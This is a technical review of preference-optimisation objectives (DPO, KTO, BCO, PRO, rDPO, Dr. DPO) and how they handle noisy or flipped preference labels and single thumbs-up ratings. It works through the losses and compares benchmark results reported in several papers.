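In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) point out that a good response that appears only once in a dataset can lose its one comparison by chance, even if nobody has made a mistake. They construct an example with three possible responses in which the starting policy is already the best available, but DPO has at least a 10% probability of making it substantially worse, regardless of the number of pairs in the dataset or the value of β.

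One remedy, dynamic labels, updates the preference labels during training, moving them towards values at which untrustworthy pairs no longer produce a gradient. This keeps the model closer to its starting point on those pairs, which helps if the starting model was good but otherwise preserves its faults. Combining dynamic labels with a new objective that favours responses the data covers well beat DPO by up to 13 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 11.5 on Arena-Hard, but these headline results reflect the combined effect of the labels and the objective.

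### When the model confirms its own errors

All these methods estimate which labels are wrong by using the predictions of a model trained on those same labels. For example, annotators may share a preference for longer answers, so that 80% of the labels in a group of pairs favour the longer answer even though the shorter one is better. A model that fits these labels gives the longer answer a probability of 0.8. With a reliability of 0.8, RE-PO then gives the wrong labels a posterior probability of 0.94 of being correct and the correct labels only 0.5, so it treats the accurate minority as the noise. Training on the resulting soft labels raises the model's probability for the longer answer from 0.8 to 0.85, and further rounds raise it more.

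Cao and colleagues acknowledge the danger for badly misaligned starting models but report that they did not see it. In their most direct check, they treated GPT-4o's labels as correct, flipped some of them in copies of UltraFeedback, and trained a small Qwen model. RE-PO's estimates of annotator reliability closely followed the true values, even with two annotators of different quality. This is good evidence that the estimates work when annotators' errors are independent, but the check did not test a bias that annotators share.

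The most informative results come from PLC-DPO. Cho and colleagues measured how well its flipped weight identifies the labels they had reversed. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen reversed pair has a higher flipped weight than a randomly chosen untouched pair, so 0.5 is chance. The AUROC was 0.73 in one test with 20% of labels reversed. In another test, they concentrated the reversals on hard pairs.

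| Flip rate, hard pairs | Average flipped weight, reversed pairs | Average flipped weight, other pairs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| 30% | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.59 |

At flip rates of 5% and 10%, the method rated the reversed labels as more reliable than the untouched ones. Cho and colleagues point out that the untouched labels contain natural errors, but such errors would mostly pull the score towards 0.5 and are unlikely to push it this far below. More likely, the model tended to favour the wrong response on hard pairs, so reversing those labels made them match its mistakes. The paper emphasises that the average flipped weight rose with the flip rate, which is true of the dataset as a whole but is little guide to individual pairs.

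The flipped weight also predicted where a reward model not used in training would disagree with UltraFeedback's labels, with an AUROC of 0.78. However, that reward model belongs to the same Skywork family as the judge in the main comparison, so PLC-DPO may have gained partly by correcting labels towards the responses the judge rates higher. PLC-DPO still came first in a smaller test with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, leading ROPO by 6 points on 80 Vicuna prompts but by only a quarter of a point on 200 AlpacaEval prompts.

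#### What warm-up, validation data and repeated labels can do

Warm-up delays the corrections until the model has learned enough to be trusted. For FA-DPO on Golden HH with 20% of labels flipped, it raised accuracy from between 77% and 85% to at least 97%. For PLC-DPO, removing both the warm-up and the confidence rule cut the average win rate from 59.0% to 48.9%. The length of the warm-up seems to matter less. With 20% of labels flipped, extending it from 7% to 30% of training left the AUROC at 0.73 and raised the win rate from 71.0% to 73.6%. Warm-up works because a model usually learns the most common patterns first. If a shared bias is one of those patterns, the model will have learned it by the time the corrections begin.

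Repeated labels help against errors that differ between annotators but, as with BA-DPO, not against a bias that everyone shares. Validation labels can expose such a bias if they come from judges who don't have it, and a modest number of them is enough to estimate the flip rate. The simplest check uses pairs with an obvious answer, where honest disagreement is negligible and any wrong label counts as an error. With 400 such pairs and a true error rate of 20%, the estimate has a standard error of 2 percentage points. Comparing the error rate on pairs where the better response is longer with the rate on pairs where it is shorter would also reveal a preference for longer responses. These error rates may not apply to close pairs, where people can be careless at a different rate and no one can say which labels are wrong.

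## What changes when people rate single responses?

Many chat interfaces let users give an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. These ratings are cheaper to collect than comparisons but harder to interpret, because each one depends on the rater's standard as well as on the quality of the response. A simple model gives the probability of a thumbs-up as

σ(r(x, y) − c),

where r is the reward and c is the rater's standard. A response with a reward of 1 gets a thumbs-up 73% of the time from raters with a standard of 0, and 27% of the time from raters with a standard of 2, even if nobody makes a mistake.

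In a comparison by one judge, c applies to both responses and cancels. So does the term β log Z(x), which links the reward to the model's log-ratio. With single ratings both terms remain, and the probability of a thumbs-up becomes

σ(β · log-ratio + β log Z(x) − c).

The correct shift therefore varies with the prompt and the rater. The two best-known objectives for single ratings replace it with a number estimated from the training data.

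### Kahneman–Tversky optimisation

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, base their loss on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value uncertain outcomes. According to the theory, people judge an outcome against a reference point, respond less and less to each further gain or loss, and feel losses more strongly than gains. KTO treats the response's log-ratio as the outcome. With k as the reference point, the score of a response is

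u = β · (log-ratio − k).

The loss is λ_D · σ(−u) for a response rated good and λ_U · σ(u) for one rated bad. Both weights are 1 by default.

The reference point k is the KL divergence of the trained model from the reference model, that is, the average log-ratio of the trained model's own responses. Because sampling those responses would be slow, KTO estimates k by pairing each prompt in a small batch with the response to a different prompt, averaging the log-ratios, and replacing a negative average with zero. Setting k to zero throughout lowered a 7B model's score by 4 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

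The weights also compensate for unbalanced data. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the good ratings 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones. Loss aversion in prospect theory would instead favour the bad ratings, which they suggest doing for tasks such as preventing toxicity. When they discarded 90% of the good responses and set λ_D to 13.3 to compensate, Llama-7B still did better than with DPO.

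#### Why contradicted ratings lose weight

The push on a rated response is λ · σ(u) · σ(−u), upwards for a good rating and downwards for a bad one. It is largest at u = 0 and shrinks towards zero as u moves away from 0 in either direction. KTO's loss is therefore redescending, and it is another redescending loss that Fujisawa and colleagues left out of their comparison. The table compares the upward push from a thumbs-up under KTO and under the ordinary logistic loss.

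| Loss | u = −5 | u = −3 | u = 0 | u = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Logistic | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

If the score can move freely, raising u from −3 to 0 for a correct thumbs-up takes about 26 units of training under KTO and about 4 under the logistic loss. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO may ignore hard but correct examples, and suggest a lower β and more passes through the data.

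#### The evidence that KTO tolerates noise

Ethayarajh and colleagues claim that KTO "implicitly ignores noisy and intransitive data". They support this with the fading gradient and a theorem about contradictory preferences. Suppose that 60% of judges prefer A to B, and β is 0.1. If the reference model favours B by more than about 58 to 1, the optimal DPO policy still gives B the higher probability, whereas a KTO update raises A's probability relative to B's. But the theorem compares DPO's optimal policy with the direction of KTO's updates. DPO also raises A's probability relative to B's when it starts from the reference model, and it stops when its margin matches the 60–40 split.

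KTO has no such stopping point. With equal weights, the losses for a good and a bad rating add up to 1 at every u, the same symmetry as in Hölder-DPO at γ = 2. Random flips that affect both kinds of rating equally therefore don't change the direction of training. Neither does honest disagreement between raters, so KTO pushes a response with 51% approval towards certainty. "KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" acknowledges that favouring the majority like this conflicts with many theories of fairness.

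Most of the experiments split preference pairs into single ratings, with the chosen response labelled good and the rejected one bad. None deliberately reversed labels. Without prior fine-tuning, KTO beat DPO on Llama models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, significantly so at 7 and 30 billion. Mistral-7B was also trained on OpenAssistant conversations and compared with the dataset's responses. With GPT-4 as the judge, it won 65% of comparisons after KTO and 60% after DPO. With human judges, it won 73% and 62%. When KTO used only one response per prompt, which cut the data by 72%, the model still won 63% with GPT-4 as the judge.

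Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute these results to noise in the public datasets. Splitting pairs does add errors, because when both responses are good, one is still labelled bad. But KTO differs from DPO in several ways, so its lead doesn't show that noise was the reason. In a more specific test, replacing KTO's σ(−u) with −log σ(u), which keeps the gradient large on contradicted labels, lowered the GSM8K score from 53.5% to 42.5%. This supports letting the gradient fade on those labels, but the wrong labels weren't identified, so the test doesn't show whether the benefit came from ignoring them.

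*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) adapts KTO to models that generate text by gradually removing noise, and *MR-Align* (2025) builds on KTO to make reasoning models more factual.

### Binary classifier optimisation

In *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) use the logistic loss directly. Binary classifier optimisation (BCO) predicts whether a response received a thumbs-up from the score

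u = β · log-ratio − δ,

where δ is a shift. The loss is −log σ(u) for a thumbs-up and −log σ(−u) for a thumbs-down.

To relate this to DPO, take one response A with a thumbs-up and another response B to the same prompt with a thumbs-down. The sum of their BCO losses is the logarithm of

(1 + e^(−u_A)) · (1 + e^(u_B)) = 1 + e^(−z) + e^(−u_A) + e^(u_B),

because u_A − u_B is the scaled margin z. The DPO loss is the logarithm of 1 + e^(−z) alone, so the BCO loss is always larger, and making it small also makes the DPO loss small.

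The gap between the DPO and BCO losses is smallest when the shift δ lies halfway between the two responses' implied rewards, which are β times their log-ratios. Suppose the log-ratios are −20 for the preferred response and −30 for the rejected one, with β = 0.1. The implied rewards are then −2 and −3, and the DPO loss is 0.31. The BCO losses for the two responses sum to 2.18 without a shift and 0.95 with δ = −2.5. Single ratings don't come in pairs, so BCO uses a moving average to set δ halfway between the average implied rewards of responses rated good and those rated bad.

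The bound also assumes that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings cover the same prompts. If a model writes well but codes badly, most thumbs-up ratings will be on writing prompts and most thumbs-down ratings on coding prompts. BCO therefore trains a small classifier to predict from the prompt alone whether a rating is a thumbs-up, and multiplies the loss on each thumbs-down by the predicted odds of a thumbs-up. If the classifier predicts an 80% chance of a thumbs-up, the loss on a thumbs-down is multiplied by four.

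This weighting also removes much of the effect of how strict or lenient the raters are. If q is the share of a response's ratings that are positive, and m is the share of all ratings for that prompt that are positive, the optimal u is the log-odds of q minus the log-odds of m. Lenient raters raise both q and m, so their leniency largely cancels out.

#### Results that conflict with KTO's

Jung and colleagues tested the shift on StableLM-2-1.6B and Mistral-7B, with GPT-4 as the judge. On Anthropic's HH dialogues, KTO improved the win rate by about half as much as DPO. The logistic loss without a shift also did worse than DPO. With the shift, the logistic loss did better on both datasets with both models, and it beat DPO in two of the four combinations of dataset and model.

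The logistic loss with a shift is close to the variant that did so badly in the KTO paper, so the two sets of results conflict on whether a fading gradient helps. Tuning may explain part of this, since Jung and colleagues used the same settings throughout, whereas Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO usually needs a learning rate 2 to 10 times that of DPO. Neither paper shows which loss works better when a known share of the ratings is wrong.

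### Two flip rates instead of one

BCO's loss has the same Bernoulli form as DPO's, log(1 + e^u) − t·u, with t = 1 for a thumbs-up and t = 0 for a thumbs-down. The remedies for noisy pairs can therefore also be used for single ratings. Label smoothing changes the two targets to 1 − ε and ε, and the noisy likelihood and the rDPO correction need only a second flip rate.

Random flips of pairs have a single rate because the order of the two responses is arbitrary. With single ratings, the two mistakes are different events. Polite users, for example, might approve a poor answer more often than they reject a good one. Let ε_up be the probability that a deserved thumbs-up becomes a thumbs-down, and ε_down the probability that a deserved thumbs-down becomes a thumbs-up. A clean approval rate p then becomes

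q = (1 − ε_up)p + ε_down(1 − p).

The noisy-likelihood loss for a recorded thumbs-up is

−log[(1 − ε_up)σ(u) + ε_down · σ(−u)],

and for a recorded thumbs-down it is

−log[ε_up · σ(u) + (1 − ε_down)σ(−u)].

The rDPO correction changes in the same way. With D = 1 − ε_up − ε_down, which must be positive, its targets are (1 − ε_down)/D for a thumbs-up and −ε_down/D for a thumbs-down.

When the two labels flip at different rates, noise can turn the minority label into the majority label. This cannot happen if both labels flip at the same rate and that rate is below one half. The values in the next table are calculated from the formulas with ε_up = 0.05 and ε_down = 0.30.

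| Clean approval p | Recorded approval q | Optimal u, logistic | Optimal u, noisy likelihood | Direction of KTO's push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.37 | −0.55 | −2.20 | down |
| 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.24 | −0.41 | up |
| 0.80 | 0.82 | 1.52 | 1.39 | up |

Most careful raters would reject the second response, but KTO raises its score because most of the recorded ratings are positive. The logistic loss also gives it a positive score, but keeps the three responses in the right order. KTO's weights can correct the error if someone knows the flip rates. The direction of the push changes at a clean approval of one half when

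λ_D / λ_U = (1 + ε_up − ε_down) / (1 − ε_up + ε_down),

which is 0.6 in this example.

The flip rates are even harder to estimate than for pairs, because a high ε_down resembles a lenient standard. Researchers can tell the two apart using obviously bad responses such as gibberish, which a lenient rater would still reject but random flips with ε_down = 0.3 would mark as approved 30% of the time.

### Proximalised preference optimisation

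Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, derive an objective for pairs, single ratings and numerical scores by splitting the DPO loss in two. The split follows from the loss's one-line form:

log(1 + e^z) − t·z = [log(1 + e^z) − z/2] − (t − 1/2)z.

The bracket doesn't contain the label t. Apart from a constant, it is the KL divergence between a fair coin and the model's predicted preference, so minimising it pulls z towards zero. Guo and colleagues call it the regulariser. The last term depends on t and is linear in z, the difference between the two responses' implied rewards, so it can be split into one part for each response.

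Averaging over all pairs gives each response a score s, its average probability of winning minus one half. The gradient of the preference term is −β · s · ∇log π_θ(y | x), summed over responses. Because the preferences enter this gradient only through s, the score does not have to come from comparisons. It can be +1/2 for a thumbs-up and −1/2 for a thumbs-down, or, for numerical ratings, the rating minus the average rating.

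The regulariser needs no labels, so it can cover unlabelled responses too. Standard DPO applies it only to the two labelled responses, which lets both probabilities fall together. Proximalised preference optimisation (PRO) treats all unlabelled responses as one "hyper response", whose probability is 1 minus the total probability of the labelled ones. This constrains the probability of each labelled response without extra sampling.

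For single ratings, the hyper response has a probability so close to 1 under both models that Guo and colleagues set its implied reward to zero. With u = β · log-ratio and α as the strength of the regulariser, the loss becomes

α · [log(1 + e^u) − u/2] − s·u.

(The paper's appendix prints an extra β in front of the regulariser, which does not follow from its general formula.) Rearranging gives

α · [log(1 + e^u) − (1/2 + s/α)u].

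This is label smoothing on the logistic loss, multiplied by α. At the default α = 2.5, the target is 0.7 for a thumbs-up and 0.3 for a thumbs-down. PRO therefore limits how far a wrong rating can move the model, but unlike KTO, it does not reduce the push from ratings that the model contradicts. At u = −5, a thumbs-up pushes about 3.5 times as hard as it did at the start.

#### Results on binary and unbalanced feedback

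Guo and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, both in its paired form and split into single ratings. They tried several values of β and reported each method's best results.

| Benchmark | DPO, pairs | PRO, pairs | KTO, single ratings | PRO, single ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 18.4% | 20.2% | 17.4% | 20.5% |
| MT-Bench | 5.52 | 6.06 | 5.98 | 6.06 |
| ARC (science questions) | 61.8% | 61.3% | 55.4% | 59.8% |
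| IFEval (following instructions) | 19.2% | 29.0% | 25.7% | 30.1% |

PRO worked about as well with single ratings as with pairs, although the ratings came from the same pairwise comparisons. Trained on numerical scores for four responses per prompt, PRO reached 49.5% on TruthfulQA, compared with 45.8% for noise contrastive alignment, a method designed for such scores.

In a separate run on the HH dialogues at β = 0.1, KTO's average response length rose from 114 to 236 and its win rate fell by 6.6%. Guo and colleagues suspect the cause is KTO's fading gradient, which also protects it from wrong ratings. Training on other examples can lower the score of a good response so far that the gradient becomes too small to correct it much.

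They then discarded 99% of either the good or the bad responses and reweighted the rest so that both kinds had equal total weight. DeepSeek-V3 compared Pythia-6.9B's outputs with the dataset's preferred responses.

| Data kept | KTO | PRO, α = 2.5 | α = 10 | α = 17.5 | α = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of good responses | 22.6% | 5.6% | 35.2% | 57.2% | 52.0% |
| 1% of bad responses | 48.3% | 48.9% | 50.6% | 47.8% | 47.9% |

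With few good responses, PRO with its default settings did much worse than KTO, and both models produced repetitive, meaningless text. Raising α to 17.5 lifted PRO above the 53.4% it had reached on the full data. This is equivalent to smoothing the label targets to 0.53 and 0.47, which keeps the optimum much closer to the reference model. Raising β a hundredfold did not have the same effect. The comparison favours PRO, because KTO has no equivalent of α to tune.

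### Tests with flipped ratings

A brief search for experiments from 2025 and 2026 found some that flipped preference pairs but none that flipped single ratings. The UDPO experiments by Wang and colleagues did not include KTO or BCO among their preference-training methods. *CompassDPO* (2026) flips up to 30% of the pairs in a safety dataset, where Dr. DPO was the best of the existing methods. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) adds flips that depend on response length, creating a bias towards shorter answers.

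These results don't transfer directly to single ratings. When a reversed pair is split into two ratings, the good response is labelled bad and the bad one is labelled good, so the two kinds of error are equally common. KTO's symmetric loss is well suited to that case. A test of single ratings would also have to reverse thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels at different rates, because KTO with equal weights can push a response in the wrong direction when the rates differ.

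## How do the objectives compare with standard DPO when tested side by side?

Several 2026 papers reverse a known share of the labels in a preference dataset, then train the same model with different objectives. Dr. DPO, which gives less weight to pairs whose labels the model contradicts, does better than standard DPO in most of these tests. It does worse when the wrong labels follow a pattern, and much of its lead is present even when no labels are reversed.

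### Random flips in safety data

*CompassDPO* reports a test on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a set of about 30,000 response pairs with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. The researchers used the safety labels, reversed up to 30% of them at random, and trained Pythia-2.8B with each objective for one pass over the data. GPT-4.1 mini then judged how often the model's response was safer than the one the dataset marks as preferred. The classifier MD-Judge measured how many responses to the 798 distinct test prompts were unsafe.

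| Method | Win rate, no added flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips | Unsafe responses, no added flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 44.2% | 45.1% | 43.2% | 41.8% | 57% | 69% |
| cDPO | 45.3% | 44.4% | 43.9% | 42.7% | 60% | 71% |
| rDPO | 46.5% | 46.3% | 44.1% | 43.0% | 58% | 66% |
| Dr. DPO | 57.4% | 56.6% | 54.8% | 52.9% | 17% | 32% |

Dr. DPO led DPO by 13 points with the original labels and by 11 with 30% of them reversed. Dr. DPO lost 4.5 points between the two conditions and DPO lost 2.4. DPO had gained little that it could lose, because the model already scored 40.2% before any alignment training. The gap didn't grow, so Dr. DPO's advantage probably didn't come mainly from resisting the added flips. It may come from resisting errors already in the original labels, or Dr. DPO may have moved the model further in the one training pass that every method received.

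The gaps between DPO, cDPO and rDPO are too small to rank them. With 2,989 test pairs, each win rate has a standard error of at least 0.9 points, and DPO's win rate rose by almost a point when 10% of the labels were wrong. The safety results also vary by classifier: with the original labels, MD-Judge rated more of cDPO's responses unsafe than DPO's, while NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard rated fewer unsafe (17% for cDPO and 19% for DPO).

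rDPO may also have run with the wrong flip rate. The researchers gave each baseline the settings that its original paper recommends, and Chowdhury and colleagues had found 0.1 best for HH-RLHF. Suppose that the clean label is always right and 30% of the labels flip. With ε = 0.1, rDPO then has its optimum at a probability of 0.75, which is hardly different from DPO's 0.70.

The paper's own method, called wDPO in an earlier version, came first at every flip rate, with win rates from 59.9% down to 55.1%. It makes two changes to each batch. The first, which starts after 30% of training, picks out a few pairs with strongly negative margins and mixes in the loss for the opposite label. This is equivalent to using soft labels chosen anew at every step, with a budget that limits the total softening in a batch. The second pulls the highest 30% of losses in the batch towards the threshold, which shrinks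 their gradients. The second change helped more than the first. Removing the high-loss pairs from the update altogether slightly improved a few safety scores, but the model did worse on general benchmarks and refused more harmless requests, so some of the labels that a model contradicts are worth learning from.

### Flips that depend on length

Random label flips leave most labels correct on every kind of pair, so a method can usually use the model's own predictions to find the wrong labels. *Learning Where It Matters* also tests flips that depend on response length and make shorter responses look better. The researchers trained Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF and measured how often it ranked test pairs correctly.

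Geometric anchor preference optimisation (GAPO) nudges the model's parameters in the direction that lowers the batch's average margin fastest. It then gives less weight to pairs whose margins drop a lot.

| Labels flipped | Random flips: DPO | Random flips: Dr. DPO | Random flips: GAPO | Flips by length: DPO | Flips by length: Dr. DPO | Flips by length: GAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.8% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.8% |
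| 10% | 62.3% | 65.4% | 65.6% | 51.7% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 64.2% | 64.9% | 54.3% | 49.2% | 58.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 62.7% | 62.8% | 54.3% | 48.3% | 56.6% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 58.8% | 59.8% | 52.0% | 44.9% | 52.0% |

With length-dependent flips, Dr. DPO was 10 points more accurate than DPO at a flip rate of 10%, but 5 points less accurate at 20% and 7 points less accurate at 40%. At 40%, Dr. DPO ranked more than half of the test pairs wrongly.

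A likely reason is that the model learned from the wrong labels to prefer short answers. Suppose the longer response originally wins half of the pairs, and 20% of all labels are then reversed, all in pairs that the longer response won. The shorter response is now the recorded winner in 70% of the pairs, so a model can fit most of the data by preferring short answers. Its preferences then contradict the correct labels on good long answers, and Dr. DPO reduces the weight of those labels, whereas DPO does not. Other redescending losses could fail in the same way because they also weight each label by how well it agrees with the model.

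The exact figures may be unreliable. DPO did worse with 10% length-dependent flips than with 20% or 30%, which suggests that a single run can be off by several points. Dr. DPO's accuracies under random flips at 0%, 20% and 40% are also identical to those Wu and colleagues published in 2024, while DPO's are not, so the researchers may have copied the earlier Dr. DPO figures instead of training it again. Dr. DPO's collapse under length-dependent flips is harder to dismiss, because Dr. DPO trails DPO by a growing amount at three consecutive flip rates.

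In another test, Mistral-7B was trained on UltraFeedback with 20% of the preference labels flipped at random. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 25.1% for SimPO, 27.4% for Dr. DPO and 27.8% for GAPO. There is no result for plain DPO, so we can't tell whether any of these methods improves on it. Without the added flips, SimPO scored 32.1% and GAPO 35.7% in the same setting, so the flips lowered GAPO's score slightly more than SimPO's.

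### How far the rankings agree

*PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared many of the same objectives on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of general instructions, after reversing 30% of the labels. It reimplemented every baseline under the same training conditions and averaged results over three random seeds. The next table shows each method's win-rate lead over DPO, in percentage points, in *PORT* and in *CompassDPO* at the same flip rate.

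| Method | Pythia-2.8B, safety data | LLaMA2-7B, AlpacaFarm | Qwen3-4B, AlpacaFarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| cDPO | 0.9 | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| rDPO | 1.1 | 5.3 | 4.1 |
| Dr. DPO | 11.1 | 4.8 | 6.2 |

None of the four methods did worse than DPO, but the gains varied widely by setting. Dr. DPO beat rDPO by 10 points on the safety data and by 2 points with Qwen3-4B, but scored slightly lower than rDPO with LLaMA2-7B. In the AlpacaFarm runs, the standard deviation across seeds was about 1 point for most methods, so rDPO and Dr. DPO are effectively level on LLaMA2-7B.

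On Anthropic's HH dialogues, Zhu and colleagues also compared random flips with annotator-temperature noise at a noise level of 40%. DPO's win rate was about 53% in both cases. Dr. DPO's fell from 61.8% with random flips to 58.5% with temperature noise. Most errors from temperature noise fall on close pairs, where the model doesn't favour either response strongly enough to reveal a wrong label.

PORT, the paper's proposed method, weights individual tokens instead of whole pairs. It sets each position's weight from the gap between how highly the model ranks the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses within the batch. It reached 67.6% with LLaMA2-7B, against 63.2% for β-DPO, the best of the other modified losses. The tables may contain an error, because they give 56.8% for DPO and 67.6% for PORT on both AlpacaFarm with LLaMA2-7B and the HH dialogues, although every other method's figure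 differs between the two datasets.

### Results without added flips

A noise-tolerant objective could reduce performance when most labels are right. *CompassDPO* tests this most widely, training four models on the original safety labels.

| Model | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 44.2% | 45.3% | 46.5% | 57.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.7% | 72.9% | 81.3% | 83.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 69.2% | 59.5% | 82.1% | 82.5% |
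| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.8% | 67.7% | 82.7% | 88.9% |

cDPO did worse than DPO on the three newer models, by up to 10 points, which fits the losses that other researchers found on planning tasks and dialogues. rDPO did much better than DPO on the same three models. On Llama-3-8B it was level with Dr. DPO, so the flip test on Pythia-2.8B probably understates what rDPO can do.

The order of the methods on the newer models matches how far each loss can move a model. cDPO stops at a modest margin, while rDPO and Dr. DPO at its default setting keep pushing the model towards certainty. The same order would appear if DPO had not moved the model far enough. Every method used β = 0.1, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and a single pass, so a smaller β or a longer run might have given DPO part of the same gain.

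The safety gains also came with more refusals. On Llama-3.2-3B, Dr. DPO refused harmless but difficult requests most often, followed by CompassDPO and then DPO. The prompt for GPT-4.1 mini lists refusing to provide harmful content as one sign of a safer response, so a model that refuses too much can still score well. When the researchers trained the same model on helpfulness labels instead, Dr. DPO's lead over DPO shrank to 2.6 points, and it scored slightly lower than DPO on the MT-Bench conversation test.

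Kim and colleagues found that Dr. DPO led DPO by only 1 point on UltraFeedback without added label flips, and DPO-PRO did worse than DPO. GAPO takes about twice as long per training step as SimPO, whereas CompassDPO takes no longer than DPO.

### Does the lead survive equal tuning?

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, compared DPO with IPO, SimPO and several other losses on Reddit summaries and UltraFeedback, using the same tuning effort for every method. For each method and setting, they tried at least six values of β and four learning rates. They also gave every method the same supervised fine-tuning stage and added a β to the losses that lacked one.

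After tuning, every alternative performed about as well as DPO or worse. Performance depended most on whether a loss compares two responses with each other or scores each one separately, and little on the exact shape of the loss. Some other comparisons favour an alternative, such as the one in *Learning Where It Matters*, where SimPO beat DPO by 5 points on Mistral-7B without added label flips. Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that many reported advantages disappear when the methods are tuned equally.

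These comparisons did not include cDPO, rDPO or Dr. DPO, and they did not flip any labels. No published comparison appears to have tuned these noise-tolerant losses and DPO equally across β, learning rate and stopping point. The results therefore give a reason to doubt the gains that appear without added flips, but they don't show that the gains under heavy label noise would vanish.

DPO's usual β of 0.1 can be far from its best value. In *GAW-PO* (2026), a paper on weighting tokens, DPO's average benchmark score peaked near β = 0.02 and fell sharply at lower values. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) got better results with a much higher β. Its preference pairs came from a language model judging its own responses, so the labels contained natural errors rather than deliberately added ones. At β = 0.1, DPO solved 5.1% of the test problems on the first attempt, compared with 13.6% in its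 best configuration, which used β = 5. The best values in the two papers differ by a factor of 250, so a comparison that fixes β at 0.1 for every method could favour or disadvantage DPO, depending on the data.

The second result suggests that a stronger pull towards the reference model can help when labels are unreliable, although Gao and colleagues saw no such benefit in their 2024 experiments. The same result also shows that tuning has limits, because even the best DPO run did worse than supervised fine-tuning. Sweeping β alone isn't enough because, as Kruzhilov points out, β also scales DPO's gradient, and retuning the learning rate can only partly compensate for this.

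### What a label-flip experiment can show

Researchers flip labels at random so that they know exactly which ones they changed, but these flips combine with existing errors. If a quarter of the original labels are wrong, a test described as comparing clean data with 30% noise actually compares 25% noise with 40%. An rDPO run that uses the added flip rate, 0.3, would therefore correct too little.

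The result can depend on whether a method is given the true flip rate. A run with the exact rate shows the best the loss can do, but developers with ordinary human data don't know that rate. A run with a fixed default, as may have happened in *CompassDPO*, can make rDPO look worse than it is. Tuning the rate on a validation set is closer to practice, but it gives the method extra attempts. If three settings are equally good and each run varies with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of the three will score about 0.85 points above their average. Researchers who pick the best run on the test set would report that difference as a gain.

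Almost every paper also ranks its own method first, but the gains often shrink when someone else runs the test. RE-PO raised DPO's win rate by up to 7 points in its own paper, but Cho and colleagues found it no better than DPO on average. A strong result for a baseline is therefore more convincing than one for a paper's own proposal, because the researchers have no stake in the baseline. Dr. DPO has several such results, including those in *CompassDPO* and *PORT*.

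Automated judges add another source of error, since they tend to favour longer responses. In the Mistral-7B test with 20% flips, Dr. DPO beat SimPO by 2.3 points after correcting for length but lost by 1.3 points without the correction. GAPO led Dr. DPO by 0.4 points with the correction and 6.6 without it. The 0.4-point lead could easily be due to chance. In a separate test without added flips, SimPO's length-controlled win rate ranged from 30.4% to 33.0% across three seeds.

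The flip tests in both *CompassDPO* and *Learning Where It Matters* rely mainly on Pythia-2.8B, a 2023 model. Larger models can memorise individual labels more easily, which would favour methods that reduce the weight of contradicted pairs. They may also recognise good answers better before training, which would make wrong labels easier to spot. Tests on a model this small would not show either effect.

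Human errors are more likely than random flips to cluster on long, difficult or unfamiliar responses, and the length-dependent test shows that a ranking based on random flips can be very misleading. A better test would train on ordinary crowdworker labels, without artificial flips, and evaluate on pairs that several experts had checked. A method that treats honest disagreement as error would score worse on this test.

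### What a practitioner can switch on

The simplest option to enable is cDPO, which only differs from DPO in Hugging Face's TRL library by a label-smoothing value. However, it has the weakest record against DPO.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the correct rDPO formula, with the minus sign, and recommends flip rates between 0.05 and 0.2. The choice of rate matters because rDPO's target rises from 1.06 to 1.33 over that range. The range includes the 0.1 that worked best on HH-RLHF, but not the error rate of 0.25 that papers often quote for that dataset.

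The cDPO loss is sometimes called rDPO, as in Sun and colleagues' formula, so developers should test an implementation on a single pair to see which loss it computes. At z = 3 and ε = 0.2, the loss should be about 0.65 for cDPO and −0.95 for rDPO.

Dr. DPO is easy to add to existing code, but its average has to include several pairs. If memory limits force the code to process one pair at a time and accumulate gradients, the average covers only that pair, and the loss becomes standard DPO without any warning.

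### The objectives in one table

The table uses the earlier example, in which careful judges prefer A with probability 0.9 and randomly flipping 20% of the labels reduces the recorded share favouring A to 0.74. The third column gives the preference probability that a model trained with each loss would learn from many such labels if the margin could move freely.

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) classifies ROPO's loss as symmetric, meaning that the loss on a label and the loss on its reverse add up to a constant. Only the term that ROPO adds to the DPO loss has this property, so the predicted probability that minimises the full loss lies between the recorded probability and certainty.

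| Objective | What it assumes known | Optimum on the noisy labels | Push from a strongly contradicted label | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | That labels are faithful draws | 0.74 | Close to its maximum | Hard to beat after equal tuning without added flips |
| cDPO | Flip rate | 0.64 | Slightly below DPO's | Often worse than DPO |
| IPO | No flip rate | 0.56 | Grows without limit | Large gains in some tests, none in others |
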